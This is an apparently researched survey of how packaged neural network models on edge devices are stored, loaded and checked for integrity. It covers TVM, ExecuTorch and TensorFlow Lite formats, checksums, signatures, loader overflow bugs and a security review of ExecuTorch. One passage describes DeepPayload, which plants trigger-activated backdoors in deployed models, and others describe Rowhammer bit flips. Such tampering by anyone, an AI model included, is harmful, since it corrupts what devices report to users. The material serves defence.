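# Integrity and tamper-resistance of packaged neural network models on edge devices

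## What a packaged model is, and what it means for one to be intact

A packaged neural network model is the file, or set of files, that a device needs to run a trained neural network. Most of it is weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the network good at its task. The rest is metadata, such as the order of the network's operations and the shape of its inputs, and many formats also include compiled code. A program on the device called the runtime loads the package and applies it to new inputs, which is called inference. Edge devices run inference where the data is produced instead of sending the data to a data centre. They include phones, cameras, robots, and the microcontrollers (single-chip computers) inside appliances and sensors.

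Neural network models now routinely run on edge devices. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the runtime of that name, which Meta built for models written in the PyTorch framework, and reports that it performs billions of inferences a day in Meta's apps and smart glasses. But once a model ships, its developer no longer controls the machine that holds it. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) points out that a data centre protects a model with several layers of security, while an attacker may simply carry off an edge device.

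A packaged model's output depends on more than its weights. *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists what a model file usually contains: the network's structure and operators, its weights, the specification of inputs and outputs, and auxiliary resources such as labels or a vocabulary. If someone swaps the "person" and "no person" lines in a person detector's label list, the device will report "no person" whenever a person is in view, even though every weight is correct.

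### One model from training to inference

Ascani and Cremon, in *ExecuTorch on Microcontrollers*, give measurements for a similar detector, a small image classifier for the Visual Wake Words task. On an Arm Cortex-M55 microcontroller, the model occupies 291 KiB (units of 1,024 bytes) of flash, storage that keeps its contents without power. The code that runs it takes another 90 KiB. Inference uses 98 KiB of working memory (RAM) and takes 21 milliseconds.

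Such a model starts on a developer's computer, where training produces the weights. PyTorch's *How ExecuTorch Works* divides what follows into export, compilation and execution. Export captures the network as a graph of basic operations such as additions and convolutions. Compilation turns the graph into a program file, often after shrinking the weights to small integers, and plans where to store intermediate results in memory. Bytes can already change at this stage, before anyone has recorded the correct ones. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, treats changes made before signing as a separate threat. According to its *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, an attacker who alters an update before its author signs it can do everything the author can.

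The package is then delivered to the device. A phone receives it inside an app or as a separate download. Many microcontrollers have no file system, so TensorFlow's *Build and convert models* tells developers to turn the model into a C array and compile it into the device's program. Google also tells them to store the array in read-only program memory. The program normally only reads this memory, but a software update or a person with a programming cable may still be able to rewrite it. During a download, a broken connection can cut the file short, and someone on the network path can substitute another file. Once delivered, the package may stay in flash memory for years, where ageing cells can lose their contents and anyone with write access can replace them.

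ExecuTorch runs a model without first copying all of it into RAM. According to PyTorch's *ExecuTorch Runtime Overview*, constant tensors, the arrays that hold the weights, point directly into the model file's data. The person detector's figures are consistent with that design, since 291 KiB of model could not fit in 98 KiB of RAM. Each inference therefore reads the weights from flash again and uses any byte that has changed there since loading.

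Larger devices often keep weights in RAM, which is less dependable than most software assumes. In March 2026 Gabriele Svelto, an engineer at Mozilla, reported that of about 470,000 Firefox crash reports in one week, about 25,000 showed signs of a bit flip, the change of one stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. A memory test that ran for at most three seconds after a crash found one genuine hardware fault for every two suspected bit-flip crashes. These figures are not a failure rate per device, because users opt in to reporting and faulty machines crash more often. They also leave out damage that causes no crash. Svelto notes that a bad bit must land on something important, such as a pointer or an instruction, to crash the program. A flipped bit in a weight would usually change the network's calculations without causing a crash.

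### Why a checksum stops accidents but not attackers

Corruption is an accidental change to a packaged model, and tampering is a deliberate one. The simplest protection is a checksum, a short number that a program computes from the data and compares with a stored value. Someone who tampers with a model may know that it will be checked this way and can use that knowledge to defeat the checksum.

A simple checksum adds up a file's bytes and keeps the remainder after division by 256. For a file of three bytes, 12, 200 and 45, the sum is 257 and the checksum is 1. If a fault flips the top bit of the middle byte, 200 becomes 72 and the checksum becomes 129, which no longer matches the stored value. An attacker who wants 72 in that position can write it and replace the stored checksum with 129. Alternatively, the attacker can lower 200 to 100 and raise 45 to 145, which keeps the sum at 257, so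 the stored checksum still matches. Real checksums catch many more patterns of accidental damage, but anyone can compute them, so an attacker can still use either method. *The AES-CMAC Algorithm* (Song, Poovendran and colleagues, 2006) describes checksums as detecting only accidental modifications.

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from data such that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. An attacker therefore can't feasibly hide a change by adjusting other bytes to compensate, but can still replace the file and the hash together. To prevent this, the reference hash must be stored where the attacker cannot write, or be protected by a key.

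A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value computed from the data and a secret key. The package's maker computes it, and the device recomputes it and compares the two. An attacker without the key cannot produce a matching value for altered data. But the device must hold the key to do the check, and Song and colleagues warn that a leaked key means the MAC guarantees neither authentication nor integrity. If a whole fleet shares one key, extracting it from a single device could be enough to forge packages for all of them.

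The publisher creates a digital signature with a private key that it never shares, and any device can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who reads the public key out of a captured device cannot use it to sign.

All of these checks run in software on the device, and that software needs checking too. The chain of checks ends at a root of trust, which is a part of the device that everything else relies on and nothing else checks. It is usually made of hardware and fixed code. Some processors also provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region isolated in hardware that the main operating system can neither read nor modify. Arm's TrustZone is a common example, and designers use it to keep keys and checking code separate from the rest of the software.

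### Integrity, authenticity, freshness and confidentiality

A packaged model has integrity if its bytes have not changed since some reference moment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *Integrity authentication*, uses the moment when a message authentication code (MAC) or signature was created for the data. By this definition, a file that was damaged before its developer signed it still has integrity, as long as its bytes don't change after that.

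Authenticity is, in NIST's wording, "the property that data originated from its purported source". Suppose a stranger trains a network, names it after a well-known vendor's product and publishes it with a correct hash. Every downloaded copy may match the stranger's original to the last bit. It has integrity and no authenticity. (Usage varies here. The broader definition in NIST's *integrity* entry counts authenticity as part of integrity, but keeping them apart makes it easier to see what a bare hash lacks.)

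A package can fail on freshness even when it is genuine, complete and correctly signed. After a vendor replaces a flawed model with a corrected version, an attacker can put the old package back, and an ordinary signature check will accept it. The IETF includes this attack in its list of threats to device software, describing it as an old but valid image with a known vulnerability.

Confidentiality, the property that outsiders cannot read the model, is independent of the other three. If a vendor encrypts its weights, an attacker who cannot read them can still change bytes of the encrypted file, and with some encryption methods the device will decrypt the result into different weights without raising an error. Conversely, a model that anyone may download can have full integrity.

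### Three attackers

How well a protection works depends on what the attacker can reach. Some attackers can replace the package's files, on a download server or in a phone's storage for example, but do not interfere with the running program. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews DeepPayload, an attack that needs only this access. Researchers inserted a hidden payload into models that developers had already compiled and deployed, without the training data or any retraining, and the models worked normally until a chosen trigger appeared. A signature check stops this kind of attacker if the software doing the check is genuine and the signing key is safe.

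A software attacker runs code on the device itself. The most powerful such attacker controls the operating system and can switch off an integrity check, or wait for it to pass and then write to memory. An ordinary process may also be able to alter a model. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks compiled into shared libraries, which are files of code and data that a running program loads on request. From an unprivileged process with no direct access to the victim's files or memory, they flipped bits in the loaded libraries using Rowhammer, a method that accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge. They assumed a shared server, so the result shows that such an attack is possible, but not how vulnerable a given phone or camera would be.

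The third attacker has physical possession of the device. Oesch and colleagues assume this attacker can read the storage, use debug interfaces, measure power consumption and attempt limited fault injection (disturbing the chip so that it makes errors). They put a laboratory that can open the chip's casing in a separate profile. They also caution against treating the profiles as successive levels of capability, since physical possession does not automatically give an attacker control of what runs inside a TEE, and software can trigger some faults.

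A claim to resist physical access may cover only some physical attacks. The IETF guidance leaves all physical threats out of scope. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a design for verifiable inference on microcontrollers, assumes an attacker who can copy the contents of flash but cannot inject faults or modify the hardware.

Huang and colleagues also consider an adversary who feeds the network misleading inputs without altering the package. Integrity checks cannot detect this attack because it does not change any of the model's bytes.

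### Conditions for crediting an output to the released model

Suppose a camera reports that nobody is in view, and someone wants to attribute that report to the model the developer released. The attribution can be correct even if the report is wrong, because a released model can be inaccurate. Oesch and colleagues also observe that checks of origin will accept a backdoored model that came through the official release process. Attributing the report to the released model still requires all of the following.

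1. The right parts belong together. Oesch and colleagues want an approved manifest, a list that covers the model, its preprocessing, the runtime, the accelerator's configuration and the allowed versions. ExecuTorch can keep program and weights in separate files, so two genuine files from different releases could meet on one device. Checking each file alone would not reveal the mismatch.

2. The loader is safe on bad input. Software may have to read parts of a package before it can verify the whole, and a malformed file that takes over the loader may also escape any later check. Safety has a price on small chips: Ascani and Cremon's advice for saving space includes switching off program verification, which frees about 20 KiB.

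3. The signature check covers everything the device will use. The IETF describes an attacker who appends extra code after a valid image. Its remedy for storage areas of fixed size is a hash over all the available space, including the part that should be empty.

4. The checking software is itself genuine. A person who controls an app can delete the comparison and leave the success message. For the same reason, Oesch and colleagues give little weight to a hash that an untrusted application reports. The check has to trace back to the root of trust.

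5. The version is current. Under the IETF's scheme every update carries a sequence number that only ever rises, and the device rejects any number lower than one it already holds. A gap remains for a device that has been offline for a long time. It may accept an update that is newer than its own software and still out of date.

6. The bytes stay unchanged after the check. Between verification and use, an attacker may replace the file in storage or alter the copy in memory, and a fault can do the same by accident. Oesch and colleagues call even a trustworthy measurement a snapshot: proof that the stored model was correct does not establish that a later inference used it.

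7. Where a distant party relies on the output, that party can confirm the other conditions. A hospital that receives a reading from a patient's monitor cannot inspect the monitor. Remote attestation addresses this with a signed or keyed statement from the device's root of trust about the software or data it holds. Kiri and colleagues stress that such a statement certifies what is installed and gives no guarantee about what the device computes afterwards. Their design therefore adds a proof that ties each result to one completed run of the inference code on the intended model.

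## How weights, code and metadata are put into one file

Packaged models are either compiled or interpreted. For a compiled package, a compiler translates the network into machine code for a particular kind of processor, and the device loads the result much as it loads other software. Apache TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, works this way. An interpreted package holds the weights and a list of operations as data, and an interpreter in the runtime carries out the operations one at a time. ExecuTorch and TensorFlow Lite use this approach.

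Both compiled and interpreted packages may store the weights in the same file as everything else or in a separate file. This choice affects what an integrity check has to cover. How much someone can do by altering a package depends partly on whether it is compiled or interpreted.

### Compiling a network into a shared library

Apache TVM's *Export and Load Relax Executables* works through a small network that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes. The 784 pixel values feed a layer of 128 units, which feeds ten outputs. Every unit and every output has one weight for each of its inputs, plus one added constant called a bias, which also counts as a weight here. The total is

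784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 weights.

At four bytes each, as 32-bit floating-point numbers, they take up 407,080 bytes, or about 407 KB.

TVM first translates the PyTorch network into Relax, its own representation of a network as a graph of operations. It then optimises the graph, for instance by merging neighbouring operations into one function. According to Apache TVM's *Relax Virtual Machine*, the compiler turns the result into machine-code functions, called kernels, and a short program in bytecode, a compact code for a virtual machine rather than for the processor. The kernels do the arithmetic, and the bytecode program sets the order in which they run.

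TVM's virtual machine has only four instructions: call a function, return a value, jump, and jump if a condition is false. The bytecode refers to weights by number. Each argument of a call is a 64-bit word in which the top 8 bits give the kind of argument and the other 56 bits give its value. If a call should pass constant 2 to a kernel, flipping the lowest bit makes it pass constant 3, so the kernel would receive the wrong array even though all the weights are correct.

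The compiler collects the results in an object called an executable, which contains the bytecode, the kernels, a table of functions, and a pool of constants that can include the weights. Some functions in the table, such as the one that compares an input's shape with the expected shape, are in TVM's runtime rather than in the package. An output therefore depends on both the package and the runtime installed on the device. According to Apache TVM, the exported library cannot run without the runtime.

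To ship the executable, a developer calls a function named `export_library`. Apache TVM's *Introduction to Module Serialization* describes what it does:

1. It saves the machine code for the main processor as object files, the usual intermediate product of a compiler.
2. It gathers the parts that are not machine code for the main processor into one block of binary data and puts that block into a further object file.
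3. It links the object files into a single shared library.

The block starts with the number of parts it contains, followed by the type and contents of each part, and then a record of which parts depend on which. A single named symbol marks the block's location, so the runtime can find the block after loading the library and rebuild the parts from it.

If the developer compiled the network for a graphics processor, the block also includes code for that processor, which the runtime passes to the graphics driver. The main operating system treats the block as plain data, so an inspection that checked only what the operating system treats as executable would miss this code.

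The executable within the block begins with a magic number, a fixed value that identifies the format, and a version string. The function table comes next, followed by the kind of memory each constant belongs in, the constants themselves and the bytecode. Apache TVM's source code writes each constant as a number for its type followed by its contents, without a checksum or hash.

### Where code and weights lie in an ELF file

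ELF, the standard Linux format for executables and shared libraries, divides a file into named sections. The `.text` section holds machine code and the `.rodata` section holds constant data.

Chen and colleagues describe how this applies to libraries from TVM and from Glow, a compiler developed by Meta. The `.text` section contains the network's structure, because the compiler has turned each layer into specialised instructions. The weights are usually in `.rodata`. TVM's current default mode also stores part of the structure as data, by placing the bytecode that orders the operations beside the constants. Another TVM mode compiles this ordering into machine code.

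Libraries built from the same network structure can have identical code (`.text`) sections even when their weights differ. Chen and colleagues used this to find bits that were vulnerable in several libraries. A defender who checks only the code section may therefore be unable to distinguish the released model from a retrained one.

When a program loads an ELF file, the operating system maps groups of sections into memory with separate permissions. Xinuos' *Object files* explains that typical code segments can be read and executed but not written. This stops ordinary writes from changing the code in memory, but it does not protect the file in storage, where anyone with write access can change any section. It also does not stop Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells without writing to them.

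### One network exported whole and split

In the TVM tutorial, one setting controls whether the weights go into the library. If they do, the export produces one file. Otherwise, the developer saves the weights separately as an `.npz` file, the Python library NumPy's archive format for number arrays, and the device needs both files.

| File | Exported whole | Exported split |
|---|---|---|
| `mlp_cpu.so` | Kernels, bytecode, function table, and all 101,770 weights (407,080 bytes) | Kernels, bytecode, function table, and any small constants such as array shapes |
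| `model_params.npz` | Not needed | Four arrays named `p_0` to `p_3`, holding the 407,080 bytes of weights |

The four arrays differ greatly in size. The weights between the pixels and the 128 units take up 401,408 bytes, those units' biases 512, the weights leading to the outputs 5,120, and the ten output biases 40.

Apache TVM recommends the split form for most production use because a developer can then replace the weights without recompiling the network. Glow can also put weights in a separate file. However, separate files can be mismatched. If a developer retrains the network and ships a new `model_params.npz`, some devices may keep the old copy next to a new library. The arrays have the same names and shapes in both versions, so the old file is still compatible with the new library.

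The tutorial's loading script would run this combination. It opens both files by their paths, takes the arrays by name and passes them to the network in order. It never compares version numbers or hashes, so it would not detect that the two files came from different releases. If the newer library also expected differently scaled inputs, the device would run an untested network.

### Model Library Format, an archive for microcontrollers

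Many microcontrollers lack the operating system needed to load a shared library. For these devices, TVM used to offer the Model Library Format as part of microTVM, its branch for microcontrollers.

Reusch's *[RFC] [µTVM] Model Library Format* proposed the format because TVM could not save a complete model to disk. TVM's build function returned a description of the network's graph, a compiled library and the weights, but TVM could save only the library. Developers had to store the graph and weights in their own way, so they wrote their own scripts to put the pieces back together.

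The new format put all the pieces into one tar archive, a file that bundles a directory tree. Apache TVM's *Model Library Format* lists the contents:

- `codegen/` has the compiled network, as object files or as C source code.
- `executor-config/` has the graph that sets the order of the operations.
- `parameters/` has the weights.
- `src/` has the network in Relay, the representation that TVM used before Relax.
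- `metadata.json` has the model's name, the time of export, the target processor, the memory needed and the format's version number.

The metadata does not include a hash of any other file in the archive, so a build script could replace the weights and leave every documented metadata field correct. The archive was also only an input to the tools that build firmware, the device's permanent software. Checking the archive therefore did not check the bytes that the device would store, which were produced later.

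TVM has since dropped microTVM. In *Questions regarding the future development of MicroTVM*, a forum thread started by LouisLi, one user said version 0.18 was the last to support it. A maintainer said it was removed because hardly anyone was maintaining it and it depended on the old Relay code. Another thread, *Phasing out Legacy Components*, acknowledged that microTVM users would not have full support at first. The Apache TVM 0.25 release notes list the removal of microTVM's last remnants.

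Nothing in TVM has replaced the format. In *Seeking Community Input*, a long-time user who compiles models for small Arm processors asked about bringing the missing features to Relax. The reply was that Relax focuses on devices other than microcontrollers, and that new work could begin outside the main project. A later post in the thread announced a proof of concept that generates C code for a Texas Instruments neural processor and uses its own runtime.

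Developers now mostly use interpreted packages to run networks on microcontrollers. TensorFlow Lite has long supported such chips. ExecuTorch is a newer option, and *ExecuTorch on Small Bare-Metal Microcontrollers* (Slattery, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) presents its use on chips that have no operating system.

### ExecuTorch's program file

ExecuTorch stores a network in a `.pte` file. The central part is a FlatBuffer, a binary format that software reads in place, starting at a root table and following byte offsets to reach everything else. Developers who want to keep weights separate from the program can store them in a `.ptd` file.

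Both .pte and .ptd files begin with a header of fixed fields. The table combines the layouts and example values from PyTorch's *pte file format* and *ptd file format*, with the numbers converted to decimal.

| Bytes | `.pte` field | Example | `.ptd` field | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Offset of the root table | 56 | Offset of the root table | 68 |
| 4–7 | Magic bytes: `ET` and two digits | `ET12` | Magic bytes: `FT` and two digits | `FT01` |
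| 8–11 | Extended header's magic bytes: `eh` and two digits | `eh00` | Extended header's magic bytes | `FH01` |
| 12–15 | Size of the extended header | 24 | Size of the extended header | 40 |
| 16–23 | Size of the program, counted from the start of the file | 752 | Offset of the FlatBuffer data | 48 |
| 24–31 | Offset of the first data segment | 4,096 | Size of the FlatBuffer data | 256 |
| 32–39 | | | Offset of the first data segment | 304 |
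| 40–47 | | | Total size of the data segments | 32 |

The digits in the magic bytes change when a new version of the format would break older readers. The `ET12` in the table comes from Meta's published schema, or formal definition, for the program, and `eh00` comes from Meta's source code for the extended header. The extended header is optional in a `.pte` file and always present in a `.ptd` file.

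In the `.pte` example, the program ends at byte 752 and the first data segment starts at byte 4,096. The 3,344 bytes between them are padding, which puts the segment at the start of a memory page so that the operating system can map it directly into memory. No field describes what the padding should contain. A check that covered only the program and the listed segments would miss changes to the padding, while a hash of the whole file would catch them.

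The program has one execution plan for each entry point into the network. Each plan lists the values the network uses, including the shape and data type of every array. It also lists the operators by name and the instructions that apply them. The runtime looks up each operator name among the kernels built into the app. An instruction can call a kernel, move a value, free memory, jump if a condition is false, or hand work to a delegate.

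A delegate is a separate library, often specific to one kind of hardware, that runs part of the network. The package stores the delegate's data as a binary block that ExecuTorch does not interpret. According to Meta's schema, large blocks are typically 10 to 100 MB. In Meta's code for XNNPACK, a library of fast routines for ordinary processors, the block starts with another header, followed by another FlatBuffer. For other hardware, the block may contain compiled code. A package for an interpreter can therefore also contain executable code, in a form that general inspection tools may not be able to read.

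Ordinary weights go into a data segment after the program. Before September 2024, exporters could write them inside the FlatBuffer instead. The program lists the offset in the segment where each array begins. If an exporter wrote the arrays of the 784-128-10 network in layer order, the offsets would be 0; 401,408; 401,920; and 407,040. All four are multiples of 16, the format's default alignment.

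One flipped bit in this list can change 401,920 to 401,936. The output layer's weights would then start 16 bytes, or four numbers, too late. Each of the 1,280 weights would take the value stored four places later, so the last four would take theirs from the biases. The stored weights would still be correct. The file would also still be well-formed, meaning that it follows the structural rules of its format, because the new offset is a multiple of 16 and lies inside the segment.

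### ExecuTorch's separate data file

Each entry in a `.ptd` file has a text key that names the data, the number of the segment that holds it, and usually a description of the array's type and shape. The example in the table is a complete 336-byte file for a tiny test network. The header fills the first 48 bytes, the FlatBuffer containing the descriptions fills the next 256, and the weights fill the last 32. The descriptions take up eight times as much space as the weights here, but in a large network the weights take up most of the file.

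PyTorch lists three uses for these files. A device that continues training a network can save the updated weights in one. Several programs can share one set of weights, which saves storage. A developer can also update the program and the weights at different times.

When a device trains the network, the weights are supposed to change, so they stop matching the developer's original hash for a legitimate reason. When several programs share a `.ptd` file, damage to that file affects them all. Updating the program and the `.ptd` file separately can leave them mismatched, as with TVM's split export. The keys guard against some errors, because a program cannot get data if it looks up a name missing from the file. But two releases of the same network will normally use the same names, so the keys won't reveal that their files have been mixed.

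### TensorFlow Lite and the model as a C array

TensorFlow Lite, which Google now calls LiteRT, puts nearly everything inside one FlatBuffer. Its schema, published by TensorFlow (2017) and extended since, defines the identifier `TFL3`, which occupies bytes 4 to 7 of the file. The root table is called Model and leads to these parts:

- operator codes, a list of the kinds of operation that the network uses
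- subgraphs, which list arrays and the operations on them in order of execution, with the main network first
- buffers, the raw bytes of the weights and of other constant data
- metadata, consisting of named entries that also point to buffers
- signatures, which give readable names to the network's inputs and outputs

Each built-in operation has a fixed number, such as 9 for a fully connected layer, the kind in the 784-128-10 network, and 18 for multiplication. The runtime already has the machine code for these operations, so the file doesn't include it. A developer can also define custom operations, which the file identifies by name and the app has to supply. Arrays refer to their weights by buffer number. Those without stored data refer to buffer 0, which is always empty.

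Many of these networks use small integers for their weights in place of floating-point numbers. The file then also stores a scale and a zero point, and the actual value of a weight is

value = scale × (stored integer − zero point).

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, the stored integer 50 stands for 1.0. If someone changes the scale to 0.04, the same integer stands for 2.0, and every other weight that uses that scale doubles too. A check that hashed only the buffers would still pass, because the scale is stored in the description of the array and the bytes of the weights would be unchanged.

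For models above 2 GB, the schema places the weights after the FlatBuffer in the same file and records their offset and size, so a tool that examined only the FlatBuffer would miss most of the model.

When a developer compiles a `.tflite` file into a microcontroller's firmware as a C array, the array contains the file's bytes unchanged. `TFL3` is still at byte offsets 4 to 7, and anyone who knows the array's address and length can read it from memory and compare its hash with that of the original file. The more common approach is to check the firmware as a whole. This covers the interpreter, the model and the code that prepares the inputs, but the developer cannot replace the model without issuing new firmware.

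### Models shipped as programs

Some vendors deliver a model as a program or library. Edge Impulse, whose web service trains networks for small devices, offers the `.eim` format for Linux, in which the model is an executable. PyTorch's AOTInductor compiles a network into a shared library. In both cases, anyone allowed to install a new model can also install new software.

In Edge Impulse's service, a network can also take several forms before it reaches a device. The company's *From PyTorch to the Edge* explains that a training block for PyTorch produces two files, a `.pte` program and a file in ONNX, a format for exchanging networks between tools. The service converts the ONNX file to TensorFlow Lite, with and without integer weights, and a developer can then obtain a C++ library or finished firmware. Every conversion produces different bytes, so a hash of the ONNX file can't be used to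 verify the firmware. The developer needs a reference hash of the final form and has to trust the tools that produced it.

IREE, another open-source compiler, usually outputs a `.vmfb` file, which its documentation calls just one way of storing a compiled program. IREE can also export the same program as C code, which developers of embedded devices prefer because they can build it with their own compiler. Two developers who build identical C code with different compilers will generally get different binaries, so a hash published for one binary would not match the other, even though both came from the same model.

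### What the choice of package means for integrity

A single file is the easiest to check, because one hash covers the weights, the metadata and any compiled code, and combining parts of two releases changes that hash. However, small updates require more work. To correct the ten output biases of the 784-128-10 network, which take up 40 bytes, a developer who exported the whole model as a compiled library has to recompile it and distribute all of it again, unless the update system can send only the differences.

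A split package needs a manifest, because checking each file alone cannot reveal a mismatched pair. A mismatch can also occur without an attacker, if a device replaces the library but loses power and restarts before it has replaced the weights. An update can avoid this by writing both new files next to the old ones and switching to them in one step.

Storing weights and code in separate files has one security advantage. An attacker who can replace only the weights file controls what the network computes, but this does not let them run code on the device. Altering a shared library can cause more than wrong predictions, because the altered code runs with all the permissions of the app that loads it, which on a phone might include access to the camera or the user's messages.

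Timing is also stricter for shared libraries, where the hash or signature check has to finish before loading begins. Linux runs any initialisation routines in a library as part of loading it, before the runtime calls any of its functions. If the runtime verifies the library only after loading it, any code an attacker put in those routines has already run.

An interpreted package limits an attacker to the operations the runtime offers, provided that the package contains no compiled code for a delegate and the interpreter handles malformed files safely. Safe handling is difficult with a FlatBuffer because the interpreter follows the file's offsets through memory, and an offset that points outside the file can cause it to read data outside the model.

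## What a loader checks, and how damaged files make it fail

A loader is the part of a runtime that reads a packaged model and prepares it for inference. It can refuse a file that is not well-formed, such as a model that lost its last kilobyte in a broken download. However, it usually cannot tell whether a well-formed file is genuine, meaning the one the developer released. For example, if someone retrains a person detector to miss anyone in a red jacket and exports it with the ordinary tools, the resulting file is still well-formed.

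Checks on form therefore protect the device from data that could crash or take over its software, but do little to protect the predictions. These checks are also hard to implement correctly. In early 2026, three consultants from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed ExecuTorch. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) lists 42 findings, most of which concern data that the runtime used without an adequate check.

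### Loading a shared library

On Linux, a standard program called the dynamic loader opens shared libraries. It handles a compiled network like any other library:

1. It reads the ELF header. The first four bytes must have a fixed value, and the header must give the right word size, byte order and processor type. A library for an Arm phone fails here on an Intel laptop.
2. It reads a table of segments, which gives each segment's position in the file, its length and its permissions, and maps the segments into memory.
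3. It loads any other libraries that this one needs and adjusts the addresses inside the new library to match its place in memory.
4. It resolves symbols, which means finding each function or variable that the library uses by name from elsewhere. A missing name normally produces an error, although many systems put off the search for a function until the first call.
5. It runs the library's initialisation routines. The runtime can then ask for symbols by name, such as the one that marks TVM's block of packaged parts.

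None of these steps examines the contents of the segments. Many ELF files contain a hash table, but it only speeds up the search for symbol names. Many also contain a build ID, usually a hash that the linker computed when it produced the file, but the dynamic loader does not recompute it.

The effect of damage therefore depends on where it is in the file. A wrong byte in the header usually makes the load fail, and a wrong letter in a symbol's name makes the lookup of that symbol fail. A wrong byte in the machine code may crash the program or change what it computes without causing an error. A wrong byte in the weights does not affect loading. If the end of the file is missing, some loaders reject the file, while others map it anyway and the program crashes when it first accesses the missing part.

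Loading a shared library runs its code, so an attacker who can replace the library does not need a bug in the loader. Loader bugs matter more for interpreted packages.

### Loading a FlatBuffer model

ExecuTorch goes through more stages to load a `.pte` file:

1. It examines the start of the file. Meta's source code has a function that needs the first 64 bytes and gives one of four results: a compatible header, an incompatible version, no header, or too little data.
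2. It compares the file's length with the length that the extended header implies. Exporters began recording the total size of the data segments with ExecuTorch 1.0, so the runtime skips this test for older files that have segments but no recorded size.
3. It may run a verifier over the FlatBuffer, depending on how the developer compiled and called the runtime.
4. It follows the offset at the start of the file to the root table, and further offsets from there to the execution plan.
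5. It constructs the tensors. For each array it reads the dimensions and data type, calculates the size in bytes, and finds either the stored weights or a place in working memory.
6. It sets up the backends by passing each delegate its own block of data. XNNPACK then reads the header and FlatBuffer inside its block and builds its own graph of operations.

The runtime executes the instructions only after all this, and some numbers from the file, such as jump targets, have no effect until then.

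A conventional parser copies a file into new data structures and can check each value as it copies. A FlatBuffer reader uses the values in place, so unless a verifier runs first, each piece of code that uses a value has to check it separately.

### What arithmetic can catch in a `.ptd` file

PyTorch's example of a `.ptd` file shows how far such checks can go. Its header places the data segments at byte 0x130 and gives their size as 0x20 bytes. In decimal:

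304 + 32 = 336, where the file ends

If a download stops after 320 bytes but the header implies a length of 336, a loader can reject the file without reading any weights. Extra bytes are harder to catch. ExecuTorch's length test for `.pte` files only requires the file to be at least as long as the header implies, so a file with bytes added at the end would pass.

Now suppose the file has its full length, but one byte of the weight data has changed. For example, the four bytes 00 00 00 40 represent 2.0, and changing the last byte to C0 gives −2.0. The offsets and sizes stay the same, and −2.0 is also a valid weight, so the file still follows the format. To detect the change, the loader would need some record of the original bytes, such as a hash.

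In the file's descriptions of its arrays, a changed letter in a key will normally make the loader refuse the file. A changed offset may do the same, or it may crash the loader or make it read the wrong data.

### How a sum can wrap round

To check that a segment lies inside a file, a loader may test whether

offset + size ≤ file length.

This test can fail because a computer stores an integer in a fixed number of bits and drops whatever does not fit. With 8 bits, the largest number is 255, and adding 1 gives 0. If a 100-byte file has a segment with offset 250 and size 20, the sum should be 270, but the computer gets 270 − 256 = 14. Since 14 is less than 100, the segment passes the test, and the loader reads from position 250, past the end of the file.

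The remedy is to make two comparisons:

offset ≤ file length, and size ≤ file length − offset.

The first comparison rejects an offset of 250. If an offset passes, the subtraction in the second comparison cannot go below zero and wrap around. The loader can instead use an addition routine that reports when the result does not fit.

ExecuTorch uses 64-bit or 32-bit integers, where a sum wraps only if one of the numbers is very large. Most accidental damage would not produce such a number, but erased flash memory typically reads as all ones, so an interrupted write could leave a size field holding the largest possible number. Adding that to an offset gives the offset minus one, which passes the test.

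Cygan and colleagues found the unsafe sum in the code that reads model files from storage and from memory, and in the code that reads `.ptd` files. They also found a problem that particularly affects 32-bit devices, which include most microcontrollers. The extended header stores 64-bit numbers, but the runtime copied them into variables of the processor's word size. On a 32-bit chip, this drops the upper half of each number, so 4,294,967,396 becomes 100.

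Multiplication can also wrap when the loader calculates an array's size in bytes, which is the number of elements times the bytes per element. With 8-bit integers, 64 elements of 4 bytes come to 256, which wraps to 0. The loader would then accept a buffer of any size, and the kernel would write all 64 elements to it. The reviewers built a test file that caused the same overflow with 64-bit integers. The runtime assigned the array a buffer of 64 bytes, and the kernel overwrote the neighbouring memory until the program crashed.

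### The Trail of Bits review of ExecuTorch

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) commissioned the review. The three consultants spent nine engineer-weeks on it between 12 January and 11 February 2026, with full access to the source code. They checked Meta's fixes at the end of April and delivered the final report on 25 June.

They rated eight findings high in severity, 14 medium and 19 low, and left one undetermined. They classified 32 as data validation, six as undefined behaviour (code whose effect the C++ language does not define) and four as denial of service.

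Not all of these findings involve attacking a device through its model. One of the eight high-severity findings concerns a Python tool that developers use to read debugging records. Others concern audio files or profiling. One is an error in a matrix multiplication routine for Cadence processors, which could produce wrong results even with an undamaged model.

The report attributes 23 findings to fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs and keeps those that reach new code, so it gradually gets deeper into the program. The reviewers wrote a small test program that loaded a `.pte` file, prepared inputs and ran the model. They used a language model to draft the first version, along with a dictionary of magic bytes and operator names that helps altered files get past the first checks. They compiled the code with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory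 out of bounds, and then confirmed each crash on a clean build.

The reviewers also searched the source code with automated tools. The usual rule sets for Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns, found nothing new. The reviewers also wrote five rules based on bugs they had already found, and these located 26 more instances. Extra compiler warnings flagged 882 places where the code silently changed an integer's sign or cut it from 64 bits to 32. Most are probably harmless, but they make the dangerous ones hard to spot.

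**What they found.** Unchecked arithmetic was the most common problem, but several other kinds of mistake had similar effects:

- A reversed comparison. When the runtime looked up weights stored inside the FlatBuffer, it rejected buffers that were larger than the array and accepted smaller ones. In one test it tried to write 16 MiB into a block of 1,896 bytes.
- A missing range check. The runtime checked the value number in a jump instruction when it loaded the model, but did not check the one in an instruction that frees memory. A bad number there could make it write a zero to the wrong place in memory.
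- A check that went out of date. The runtime confirmed that certain entries in a list were arrays, but a later instruction in the same model could replace one of them with something else.
- Loops without an exit. A jump instruction could point to itself. XNNPACK could also search forever for the next operation to run if two operations each needed the other's output.
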